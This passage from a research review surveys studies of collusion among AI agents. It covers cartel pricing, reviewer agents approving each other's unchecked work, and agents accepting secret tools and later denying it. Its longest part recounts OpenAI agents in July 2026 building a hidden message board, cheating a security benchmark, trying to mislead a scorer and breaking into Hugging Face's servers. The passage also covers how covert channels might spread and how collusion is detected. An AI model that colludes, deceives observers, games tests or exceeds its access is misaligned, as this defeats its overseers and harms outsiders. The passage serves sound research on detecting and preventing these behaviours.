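| Prompted rules | A written ban on collusion in their instructions | No reliable improvement |
| Enforced rules | A public list of offences and penalties, which a separate program applied | Severe collusion in 5.6% of runs |

The failure of the written ban is consistent with the vending-machine tests, where Fable 5 stated the rule correctly and then looked for a way around it. It is also compatible with Fish and colleagues' finding that a few words in the instructions changed prices considerably, because those words changed which strategies the agents thought of trying without changing their goal of profit. To obey a ban, agents would have to give up profit while still under instructions to pursue it.

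Enforcement can remove the extra profit from collusion. In the market with two sellers and 100 buyers, collusion earns each seller 300 more per round than competition does. If the enforcing program catches a colluding seller in one round out of ten, a fine of more than 3,000 removes that gain. If it catches the seller in only one round out of twenty, the fine has to exceed 6,000. In a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, told companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance". A company that has to pay the fine has a reason to consider buyers' losses when it chooses its software.

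The enforced rules worked on agents that had not been selected for evading them. If a developer kept and copied the most profitable agents after each run, an agent that colluded without the enforcing program detecting it would earn 300 a round and pay no fines, while its honest competitors earned close to nothing. The study did not test this. A low rate of detected collusion after many rounds of this selection would be much harder to interpret than the 5.6% found when agents first encountered the rules.

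## Agents that approve each other's unchecked work

The program that enforced the rules in the *Institutional AI* experiment was separate from the sellers it fined. An overseer with hundreds of agents may lack the resources for separate checkers and have the agents check each other instead. For example, one agent writes code, another reviews it, and the overseer reads only the verdict. If the two agents approve each other's work without looking at it, the overseer no longer knows which work is sound.

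### A reward for breaking the rule

Shi, Zhang and Yang built a simple version of this arrangement in *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026). Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and reuse it in *PROVE*. Two agents work together for ten episodes and remember the earlier ones. In each episode, each agent does its own task, such as deciding whether a piece of code has a bug. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work.

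An agent may accept its partner's work only if it has received the complete log of every tool the partner used. A log typically has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but the messages in an episode can carry only about 1,000. The complete log therefore never arrives, and the agent must always reject.

The reward favours accepting unseen work over rejecting it. Both agents receive 10 points for each verdict that matches the true quality of the work. If both did their tasks correctly, they get 20 points by accepting each other's work and nothing by rejecting it. In Luo and colleagues' runs, agents solved about 87% of their tasks, so accepting unseen work earned an average of 8.7 points per verdict and rejecting it earned 1.3.

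Penalizing agents for approving faulty work would not easily fix this, because competent agents rarely do so. Luo and colleagues calculate that at 87% accuracy, the extra penalty for a wrong approval would have to be more than 11 times the reward for a correct verdict. By the same formula, it would have to be 36 times at 95% accuracy.

Shi and colleagues count an episode as collusive if both agents accept without the log. This happened at least once in 93.6% of the games they ran with ten models. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues re-analysed, the share of collusive episodes ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks and colluded in 82% of episodes. But skill does not explain all of the variation, since Gemma colluded least and still solved 86% of its tasks.

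Collusion began either when agents agreed in their messages to accept each other's work, or when an agent relaxed the rule in its private notes after learning that its rejections had been wrong. One agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and then accepted the work. Of 100 agents running Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a note like this before they first accepted work without the log.

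The overseer loses real protection. In Luo and colleagues' runs, which included a version without the tight message limit, untrained Qwen3.6 agents rejected only 25% of faulty work.

### Collusion after the reward stops

An overseer who discovers the problem could stop the reward, fine the agents, replace one of them or erase their memories. Cahyono (2026) compared these responses in *Sticky Collusion*, using a shorter version of the game with only code tasks. Cahyono saved each pair's history once both agents had accepted in two episodes, then resumed that history under different conditions. The experiment used three models, with 15 saved histories for each, and 1,325 runs in total. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

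| What Cahyono changed | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Stopped the reward without telling the agents | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Stopped the reward and told them | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Fined each unverified acceptance 10 points, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Imposed the same fine and named the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
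| Stopped the reward and replaced one agent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stopped the reward and wiped both memories | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude in any of their ten episodes. The reward was therefore needed to start the collusion but not to continue it.

These figures may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono used only pairs that began colluding within ten episodes. The type of task also matters. In a small test with database searches, GPT-6 Luna pairs colluded in 12 of 25 episodes after the reward stopped without notice, but only 1 of 25 when Cahyono told them it had stopped.

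### What a new partner learns

Replacing one agent ended the pair's collusion when there was no reward, but the remaining agent often kept accepting unverified work. It did so in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6 Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The newcomers, which ran the same model with an empty memory, never accepted unverified work.

As Cahyono notes, collusion between pricing programs trained by Q-learning tends to break down when a program faces a new rival, because each has learned to respond to one particular partner. The language-model agents had instead learned to accept a summary as good enough evidence, which they could do with any partner.

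When the reward continued, collusion usually returned. The next table counts the pairs in which both agents accepted at least twice within five episodes of the replacement.

| Model | One colluder stayed | Both agents were new |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model. A pair with one remaining colluder can reach collusion faster than an entirely new pair even if the newcomer learns nothing from its partner, so a faster return does not by itself show that colluders recruited newcomers. With the reward on, GPT-6 Luna's remaining colluders accepted 75% of the time, compared with 31% for agents in entirely new pairs. If partners decide independently, a colluder and a newcomer would both accept in about 23%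 of episodes, and two newcomers would both accept in about 10%.

GPT-6 Luna newcomers accepted slightly more often (40% of the time) when paired with a colluder, but the difference could be due to chance. The evidence of influence is stronger for Gemini, whose newcomers accepted 49% of the time with a colluder and 22% with another newcomer. The feedback may have contributed to this influence, since it marked newcomers' own rejections as wrong and their partners' acceptances as right.

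Newcomers that kept rejecting also made the colluders accept less often. With the reward off, GPT-6 Luna's colluders accepted 88% of the time alongside their old partners and 73% of the time alongside such a newcomer. For Gemini, the rate fell from 100% to 56%.

### How a habit could become a tradition

Researchers who study human cultural evolution use similar replacements. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* describes designs in which newcomers gradually replace experienced members of a group, and old and new members can influence each other. In one such experiment in 1961, Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell placed naive participants among stooges who exaggerated the size of a visual illusion. The participants went along with the exaggeration, which persisted for several rounds of replacement after the last stooge had left, then faded.

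Cahyono's experiment covers only the first step of such a process. To show that the habit had become a tradition, an experimenter would have to let a newcomer pick it up, stop the reward, replace the remaining original colluder, and see whether the next newcomer also began to accept. The results suggest that the next newcomer would not, because newcomers never accepted without a reward.

The habit of colluding depended on memory, and each model relied on different parts of it. Deleting past messages ended collusion in GPT-6 Luna and cut it to 45% in Gemini, but had no effect on DeepSeek. Deleting private notes made little difference to any of them. In a small test with five GPT-6 Luna histories, the agents remembered only their last five episodes. After the reward stopped, they colluded in 24% of the first five episodes and in none of the next five, when they no longer remembered the rewarded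 episodes. With full memory, the rate stayed at 72%. The agents seem to have kept colluding because they remembered being rewarded for it, since repeating the habit without a reward was not enough to sustain it.

An agent that inherits its predecessor's records might pick up a habit more easily than one that only talks to a colluder. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using a simulated investment fund. The agents had to maximise profit while messages pressed them to choose companies with low emissions instead. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, gave in, and the newer models did not. But some of the newer models did drift from the goal when they took over a fund along with GPT-4o-mini's record. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

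The experiment was not about collusion, and a version set in an emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting. Still, developers often let agents share notes or continue each other's work, and these practices would give a new agent the kind of record that Cahyono's newcomers lacked.

An observation in a record can also become a rule as it passes from one reader to the next. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, people passed on short stories about imaginary creatures, some of which could not safely eat purple berries. New norms emerged along chains of only four generations. A note that "rejections lost us points" might likewise become "always accept summaries" after a few agents rewrite it.

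### Making do, or colluding?

These agents may not have been colluding. Their instructions were to maximise reward while following a rule that made it impossible to approve good work. An employee in that position might reasonably decide that a summary is enough.

Several of Cahyono's results support this explanation. After the agents were told that they could now send complete logs, Cahyono made one agent's work faulty. The colluding partners accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6 Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Repairing the channel therefore got the agents to check each other's work again at once, even though they kept their memories.

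The GPT-6 Luna agents that colluded also behaved well in other ways. When an auditor asked whether the log had arrived, they answered truthfully all 60 times, although doing so lost their partner 10 points. When the partner admitted that the work might be wrong and asked for a favour, they accepted it in only 2 of 27 cases. When Cahyono replaced the rule with one they could satisfy, they generally followed it.

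But agents could obey the original rule by rejecting everything, as the pairs without a reward did, so the difficulty of sending logs does not by itself explain why the other pairs accepted.

An agent might still sincerely conclude from the feedback that the overseer cared more about accurate verdicts than about complete logs. The fine with an explanation is the best test of this, because agents learned from it that they had broken the rule, and it made rejecting at least as profitable as accepting, however good the partner's work was. GPT-6 Luna's collusion fell to 19%, as we would expect if it had mostly misunderstood. DeepSeek and Gemini kept colluding in more than 80% of episodes, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding or as an attempt to earn more.

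In a version of the game where complete logs could be sent, Luo and colleagues found that untrained agents still accepted work without one in 47.5% of their verdicts, or 35% under a less strict test that ignores differences in formatting. This is further evidence against the idea that agents accepted work without complete logs only because they couldn't get them. The result is compatible with the success of the repaired channel, because Cahyono's settings describe the delivery of the faulty work as scripted. Cahyono's experiment apparently shows that agents read a log and act on it when they receive one, but Luo and colleagues found that agents often don't insist on getting one.

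Accepting unchecked work is collusion by the definition used so far, because it defeats the overseer's purpose while raising both agents' reward. But it needs less coordination than a cartel. A seller that keeps its price high loses money if its rival undercuts it, whereas an agent in this game gains by accepting unchecked work regardless of what its partner does. Only 9 of Cahyono's 45 histories began with an explicit agreement. In most of the others, two agents seem to have separately concluded that they could ignore the same rule.

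### Secret tools that agents could refuse

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered agents secret tools without giving them an impossible rule to work around. Each agent played a game against three others and was offered a tool to share with one of them. One tool was a private message channel, and the other was a strategic hint that only the two partners would see. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Agents could refuse without penalty, and the tool became active only if the chosen partner also agreed.

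Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. These ten include the seven smaller or older open models that the table leaves out. The table's last four rows come from a later test that used newer models and omitted the warning about ethics.

| Model | Accepted when the offer said "unfair" (channel / hint) | Accepted a neutral description (channel / hint) | Accepted when the offer raised ethical concerns (channel / hint) |
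|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% / 98% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 3% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% / 0% | 58% / 90% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 49% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% / 68% | 100% / 100% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% / 28% | 100% / 100% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 56% | – |
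| Claude Opus 5 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 100% | – |

The instructions to win explain some of this. Without them, GPT-4.1 accepted the hint only 14% of the time, though it still always accepted the channel. Refusals can mislead too, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused tools that were available to every player on equal terms.

Zeng and Rudzicz conclude from the neutral offers that models may refuse the word "unfair" rather than the tool itself. That seems a sound warning to testers, since someone who wants agents to collude has no reason to call the tool unfair. But accepting a neutral offer is weak evidence of willingness to cheat, because an agent could easily assume that a private channel from the game's designer is part of the game. When the offer no longer mentioned the designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the unfair channel fell from 100% to 52%.

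In Liar's Bar, one of the games, players put cards face down and claim that they match a target, and the next player can challenge the claim. Zeng and Rudzicz let four small models play with the tools. Once partners had a private channel, they challenged 31% of claims instead of 98%, and 74% of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. Their scores rose from about 10 to 32 points per game, while the other players' scores fell from 3.9 to 3.1. Unlike in most of Cahyono's histories, the agents explicitly agreed to stop checking each other.

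Some of the newer models later denied having accepted a tool. When an observer could see only its public report, Claude Sonnet 5 denied accepting a secret tool every time it had accepted one. GPT-5.5 denied accepting the channel in 47% of such cases when there was no penalty for admitting it, while Claude Opus 5 never lied. Denials were rare when the observer could check the record. The truthful answers that GPT-6 Luna gave Cahyono's auditor therefore don't justify relying on agents' reports about themselves.

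### Training agents to insist on evidence

Luo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.6 agents not to accept unchecked work. Their training score depended on the evidence behind each verdict:

| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| The complete log arrived, and the verdict is correct | +1 | +1 |
| The complete log arrived, and the verdict is wrong | −1 | −1 |
| The complete log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

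Rejecting work that arrives without a log now scores better than accepting it, however reliable the partner is. After the agents trained on 192 games of six episodes each, the share of collusive episodes in ten-episode games with new tasks fell from 65% to 1%. The agents solved about as many of their own tasks as before and accepted work just as readily when it came with a complete log. They still received the original reward and feedback during play, so the training had changed how they responded to the same incentive.

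A trained agent also rarely accepted without the log when paired with an untrained one, doing so in 8.5% of its verdicts. The untrained partner's behavior changed little. It accepted without the log in 69% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when paired with another untrained agent.

This training is a form of selection, but it selects against collusion. Shi and colleagues, Cahyono, and Zeng and Rudzicz changed incentives, memory or the wording of an offer. None of them used agents' scores to decide which agents to keep or copy. Cahyono did replace agents, but without regard to their scores.

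Selection on the game's reward would probably favour collusion strongly. At 87% accuracy, a pair that always accepts earns an average of 17.4 points per episode, compared with 2.6 for a pair that follows the rule. Whether the habit of always accepting spreads would depend on what the developer copies. Copies that keep a successful pair's memories would probably keep accepting, while copies with empty memories would start by rejecting, as the agents did when Cahyono wiped their memories. Reinforcement learning on the same reward could instead build the habit into the model's weights, so wiping its memory would not remove it. Luo and colleagues expect such training to reinforce collusion, but they did not test it.

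## The OpenAI agents that organised to cheat their tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI accidentally ran something close to a test of whether agents would return to a habit after losing their shared records. On July 6, it replaced a shared software store after a security breach, and the replacement erased a message board that its agents had secretly built there. New agents started work the next evening with no old messages to read. About 20 hours later, some of them were exchanging messages, and within days they had organised a joint effort to cheat on a test and had attacked another company.

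Two reports describe these events: OpenAI's own technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the second, three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had records of about 1,300 agents, including the agents' written reasoning, and relied on other AI agents to read most of the records. These AI readers made many mistakes, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

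### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can break into a program through one specified weakness. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. About 95% of those in the attack ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI counted 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

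The main board began late on July 8, when an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for ideas where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out the correct flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that a scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly, so they tried to mislead the scorer and alter the records. OpenAI had not set up such a check. According to METR, agents could have earned perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had.

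The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this effort. About 700 agents took part, most of them trying to learn how the scorer worked. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined, most of them quickly. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. The attack faded on July 12, when many agents stopped running at the same moment for unknown reasons. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

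This was collusion under both parts of the definition used so far. It harmed an outsider, Hugging Face, and it defeated the overseer's purpose, because OpenAI wanted to measure how well each agent could do its own task.

### Dividing the work

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger compute budget. The founder sent it a file of findings, and the new agent became the main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. Nine of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents.

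The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. One agent could be the "owner" of a resource, and any agent could post HOLD to pause changes or VETO to block a plan. In one case, an owner stopped responding while something the team needed was missing. A team-mate hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could make changes. It looked for a precedent, announced a countdown and acted when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the team-mate. The rules worked less well in another case, when an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead.

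An agent once asked the board whether it could email an outsider, the owner of a private dataset, from an account that the agents had no right to use. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent obeyed. A shared rule against deceiving people would be a prosocial norm, but this group applied it while breaking into computers.

The agents copied good ideas from each other, as in cultural evolution. When the board became crowded, one agent created a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. Eight hours after that, a third agent created a mailbox, and a fourth copied it within minutes. The fourth agent's mailbox eventually collected 124 entries.

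After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check who wrote a message. Unlike the Southampton team's code words, these signatures served to identify individual agents, and the board stayed open to any agent that found it.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments, which METR calls "self-risking experiments", could end an agent's run or make its task unwinnable. Others could produce information only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, too late for it to use the results. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for volunteers among agents with little budget left.

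Some agents needed persuading. One had promised to take part, reasoning that "We should obey collective," but then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose because it had already seen its flag improperly, and that the result could save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness" favoured going ahead. It apparently decided to take part, though METR did not confirm that it did.

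A second agent still had a very large budget. Others told it to sacrifice its run, and it agreed after reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". A third volunteered for a test that might crash it, and the others never heard from it again. They then warned everyone not to repeat the test.

Agents still considered their own interests. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment set it up for its own run, then removed it minutes before submitting. It had estimated that the experiment might help in less than 5% of cases and ruin its task in more than 20%.

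Most of the volunteers METR describes were short of budget or believed they were already disqualified, so they thought they were giving up little. But the check they feared did not exist, so an agent that already had its flag was giving up a perfect score.

### OpenAI's explanation

METR did not investigate how this behaviour arose in training, because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question. The main account of the cause therefore comes from OpenAI itself, though much of the evidence in that account is unflattering to the company.

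The first message board appeared during training, two months before the attack. On May 12, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. By May 26, agents were using information from the board to reach the internet, which they were not supposed to do. In late June, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to a test whose agents were using the software store as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. While this first board was in use, OpenAI trained the internal research model that later drove the attack.

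OpenAI says training had rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools could not do this. It took control of parts of the system it was not supposed to use, changed the time and was also rewarded. When OpenAI later reviewed the models' written reasoning, it found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the attack.

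Impossible tasks make this problem worse. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models what happens when a grader makes mistakes during reinforcement learning. The outcome depends on

**J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted**

Training eliminates wrong answers if J is positive and makes them dominant if J is negative. Suppose an honest solution counts as correct and a cheat as wrong. A grader that accepts 90% of honest solutions and 20% of cheats has a J of 0.7, so training removes cheating. On an impossible task, no honest attempt can pass, so even a grader that accepts only 1% of cheats rewards only cheating.

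OpenAI also blames its models' persistence. They rarely gave up, and the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to explore places it should not have entered and find the board.

The agents may have learned to work together through multi-agent training, in which OpenAI teaches models to delegate work to subagents and exchange information through an official tool. OpenAI believes the models generalised from this tool to improvised channels, and that reward then reinforced the habit in the rare cases where it appeared. The same training may explain why agents took on other agents' goals. METR reports that agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions, and that one researcher connected this to the models' collaboration training.

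OpenAI's figures support some parts of this account better than others. In one training run, agents tried to explore forbidden parts of their environment more often over time, as we would expect if reward favoured these attempts. But the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, and only the more serious kind, such as sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. Reward may have favoured messages that brought useful answers, or a more capable model may simply have found more useful things to share. There was no neutral control to distinguish between these explanations.

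After the incident, OpenAI found that agents could become over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions it uses in its products. Training therefore had not made the models break into systems regardless of the circumstances. However, the test did not measure whether agents would still help each other cheat.

### Shared goals, identical copies and imitation

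The agents may not have needed any training in collusion. They had a common problem, most of them ran the same model, and they could see what the others were doing.

METR used an AI agent to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not check the classifications in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
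|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or returning a favour | 21 |

A shared goal explains most of this. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task. METR noticed no free-riding, although a shared benefit ordinarily tempts members of a group to let others do the work. One likely reason is that these agents gave up little by working for the group, since an agent that cannot solve its own task has few other uses for its remaining budget.

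Agents helped when they could no longer benefit, which the shared goal does not explain. Some wrote that a contribution would help only their peers and called it altruistic. Others spent time on problems unrelated to their own tasks.

The agents probably found it easier to cooperate because they were copies of one model. They often understood very terse messages at once, which METR thinks may be because they were similar models working on similar tasks. Copies also tend to have the same ideas. The agent that founded the main message board did not know that another agent had started a different one about five hours earlier, and two agents invented the mailbox separately. Copies can therefore develop the same practice without inheriting it from earlier agents.

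Copies of the same model could also have followed the superrational argument for helping a near-duplicate, though there is little evidence that they did. Agents mentioned fairness and returning favours, but none of METR's categories describes this argument. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined, so the group was not made up only of copies of one model.

Anderson also describes similar behaviour in another developer's model. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs. This makes it less likely that the behaviour came from an accident specific to OpenAI's training. But Anderson suspects that Anthropic trains models to work with subagents in a similar way, so the two cases may still share a cause.

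Agents paid attention to what others did. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of the agents on the board after one of them showed that the attack could work. Imitation could explain this rise, but so could the news that the attack worked, which gave each agent a better reason to join. An experimenter could separate these causes by telling some agents that the attack worked without showing them how many others had joined.

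The figure of over 90% also does not measure how a typical agent would respond. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents used the board, and Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find it unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents in the group had therefore largely selected themselves, which may also explain why so few objected. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part.

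### Could reward have favoured self-sacrifice?

As in the tournament example, training on individual scores discourages sacrifice. If agent A ruins its own run to learn something that lets agent B pass, training weakens what A did and strengthens what B did, such as reading the board and using the answer. The model learns to accept help rather than give it when doing so lowers its own score. In a simple simulation by Soubki and colleagues, traits that accompanied low reward also became rarer.

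A and B may have identical weights, but this high relatedness, in the sense of Hamilton's rule, is not enough to make self-sacrifice spread here. An animal's sister can pass on the gene for helping even if she never helps anyone, whereas training strengthens only the choices B made.

Sacrifice could survive training in at least three ways. First, it may not lower an agent's score. If a task is impossible and every attempt scores zero, an attempt that helps others scores no worse than the rest, so training neither encourages nor discourages sacrifice. The July volunteers mostly thought they were in this position.

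Another possibility is that willingness to take risks occurs together with a habit that earns reward. The invented figures below show how this could work for a model that attempts 100 tasks.

| What the model does | Solved alone | Gained from the board | Lost through risky experiments | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Uses the board and refuses risky experiments | 60 | 5 | 0 | 65 |
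| Uses the board and accepts risky experiments | 60 | 5 | −1 | 64 |

If the model either works alone or does everything requested on the board, training favours using the board, and self-sacrifice spreads with it. Once some runs use the board but refuse the risky experiments, those runs score best. Training should then reduce self-sacrifice, but slowly, because refusing gains a run only one more task in a hundred.

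The remaining possibility is a shared score. If developers reward a main agent and its subagents for their joint result, a subagent can receive credit for giving up its own part of the work for the team. Goodman's tournament learners developed their helper role under this kind of reward. A model might learn to defer to a coordinator in team training, then do the same on a message board where it has no stake in the result.

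The July evidence fits a mixture of these explanations. The models probably learned to cheat from reward, and perhaps also to look for help from other agents. They are less likely to have learned from it to sacrifice themselves unconditionally, since they weighed what they would lose and sometimes refused. Their habit of deferring to coordinators and their mistaken belief that they had little to lose explain most of the remaining behaviour. If OpenAI had used the test's scores for training, it would have favoured selfishness, because agents that left the group and submitted their flags would have passed, while the volunteers who wrecked their runs would have failed.

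### Training for whatever works

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) predicts that, for the same amount of computation, training on more varied tasks favours strategies that work across environments over tricks that work in only one. One such strategy is to work out what earns reward and do that. The paper, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring why a trait becomes more or less common during reinforcement learning. The toy model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result.

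Asking other agents for help could be another such strategy. In May, agents asked for help looking for a missing file about proteins, and in July they asked for help breaking into programs. A message board can help with almost any task that others have attempted, while a trick for one program is useless elsewhere.

Evidence on whether training makes models seek reward in general is mixed. In July 2026, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Versions from later in training sided with the grader more often. But the blogger vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. So reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking, though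 the two results do not show which difference between the models mattered.

Applying a framework like van der Weij's to OpenAI's training records could help to settle what caused the July events. If attempts that used an improvised channel scored higher than other attempts at the same task, reward was favouring the channel. If they scored no higher, the habit more likely spread from multi-agent training or arose afresh each time. The same comparison could also show whether agents that gave help scored worse than agents that only received it.

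### Does removing message boards favour hidden ones?

Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that shutting down the message boards an overseer finds could make the problem worse over time, because any process that removes rogue groups of agents leaves behind those that are hardest to find and quickest to re-form. Anderson expects the survivors to be more covert and more persistent, and therefore more ambitious. For example, agents built a new board after OpenAI replaced the software store in July.

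Suppose 100 groups of agents communicate openly and 100 hide their messages. If a monitor removes 90 of the open groups and 30 of the secretive ones, 10 open and 70 secretive groups remain, so the secretive share rises from 50% to 87.5%. If new agents then learn from the survivors, most of them will learn to hide their messages.

This argument requires groups that survive at different rates and pass on their traits. The July replacement does not meet the first condition, because it erased the whole board and left no surviving groups. The model survived, and OpenAI had trained it while the old board was in use. The argument therefore applies better to training. If OpenAI penalised the improvised channels it detected and unknowingly rewarded those it missed, the model would learn to use channels that OpenAI misses.

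There is also pressure in the opposite direction, because a group can grow only if new members can find it. The agents in July labelled their messages so that the messages would appear first in a list, and newcomers joined within hours. METR found frequent attempts to get past automated security checks, but only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people. If the group had hidden itself better, it might have recruited far fewer than 1,200 members.

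Anderson also has doubts, because the July agents never moved beyond the modest goal of passing their test and it is unclear whether ambitious goals spread more easily than modest ones. Accounts of the incident will almost certainly enter future models' training data, and some OpenAI models had already encountered the message board during training. This could strengthen the tendency to collude with each generation, but Anderson does not expect a large effect. The behaviour would also be less worrying if it came mostly from training with subagents than if models had learned collusion as a general way to succeed.

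A second OpenAI message board, with about 18,000 posts, came to light in September 2026. It is a separate case from the July board but may not be independent evidence about the cause. If the agents on both boards ran on models with the same training, one habit learned in that training could explain both cases. If the agents on the second board ran on a model that had never encountered such a board, they more likely worked out the idea themselves.

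A direct test would compare versions of the research model that OpenAI saved before and after the first board appeared in May. Each version would attempt the same impossible tasks, with a shared store but no old messages. Training would be the likely cause if only the later versions built a board. If the earlier versions built one too, being copies with a common problem would be enough to explain it. METR could not run experiments on this model. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it, and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either.

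## Detecting collusion among AI agents

After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators could read the message board the agents left behind, but other colluding agents may leave no such record. An overseer can still compare their results with what honest agents would achieve, read whatever messages exist, rerun the situation with something changed, or look inside the models. Each method needs a different kind of access, and each can miss collusion or mistake honest cooperation for it.

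### Comparing results with a benchmark

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion by regret, the gap between the best possible result and the actual one. The agents share a task, such as dividing software tickets among engineers, moving patients and supplies around hospitals, or scheduling meetings. The experimenters wrote the scoring rule, so they can calculate the best possible result.

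In a small example, four agents each choose one of six tickets, worth 10, 9, 8, 7, 3 and 2 points. A ticket that two agents choose is worth nothing, so the best possible total is 34. Agents A and B have a private channel. They agree to take the two best tickets, and they falsely tell C and D that the next two are unavailable.

| Agent | Points earned | Most it could have earned, given the others' choices | Regret |
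|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The team earns 24 points, so its overall regret is 10. The coalition advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus the coalition's, or 5.5. But if A and B always take the two best tickets without lying, and C and D take the next two, the total is 34 and every agent's regret is zero, so the measure doesn't detect the favouritism. It can also wrongly indicate collusion, because C and D might have misread the list on their own. Nakamura and colleagues therefore compare each team with a control team that has no private channel.

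A benchmark also depends on what the score includes. If the score counts only the hours that two agents save each other, agents that trade false paperwork get the best possible score, so their regret is zero.

Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models by giving two agents a private channel without telling them to collude. The coalition advantage rose in 11 models. If the channel had no effect, it would still rise by chance in about half of them, so this is weak evidence that models collude unprompted. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

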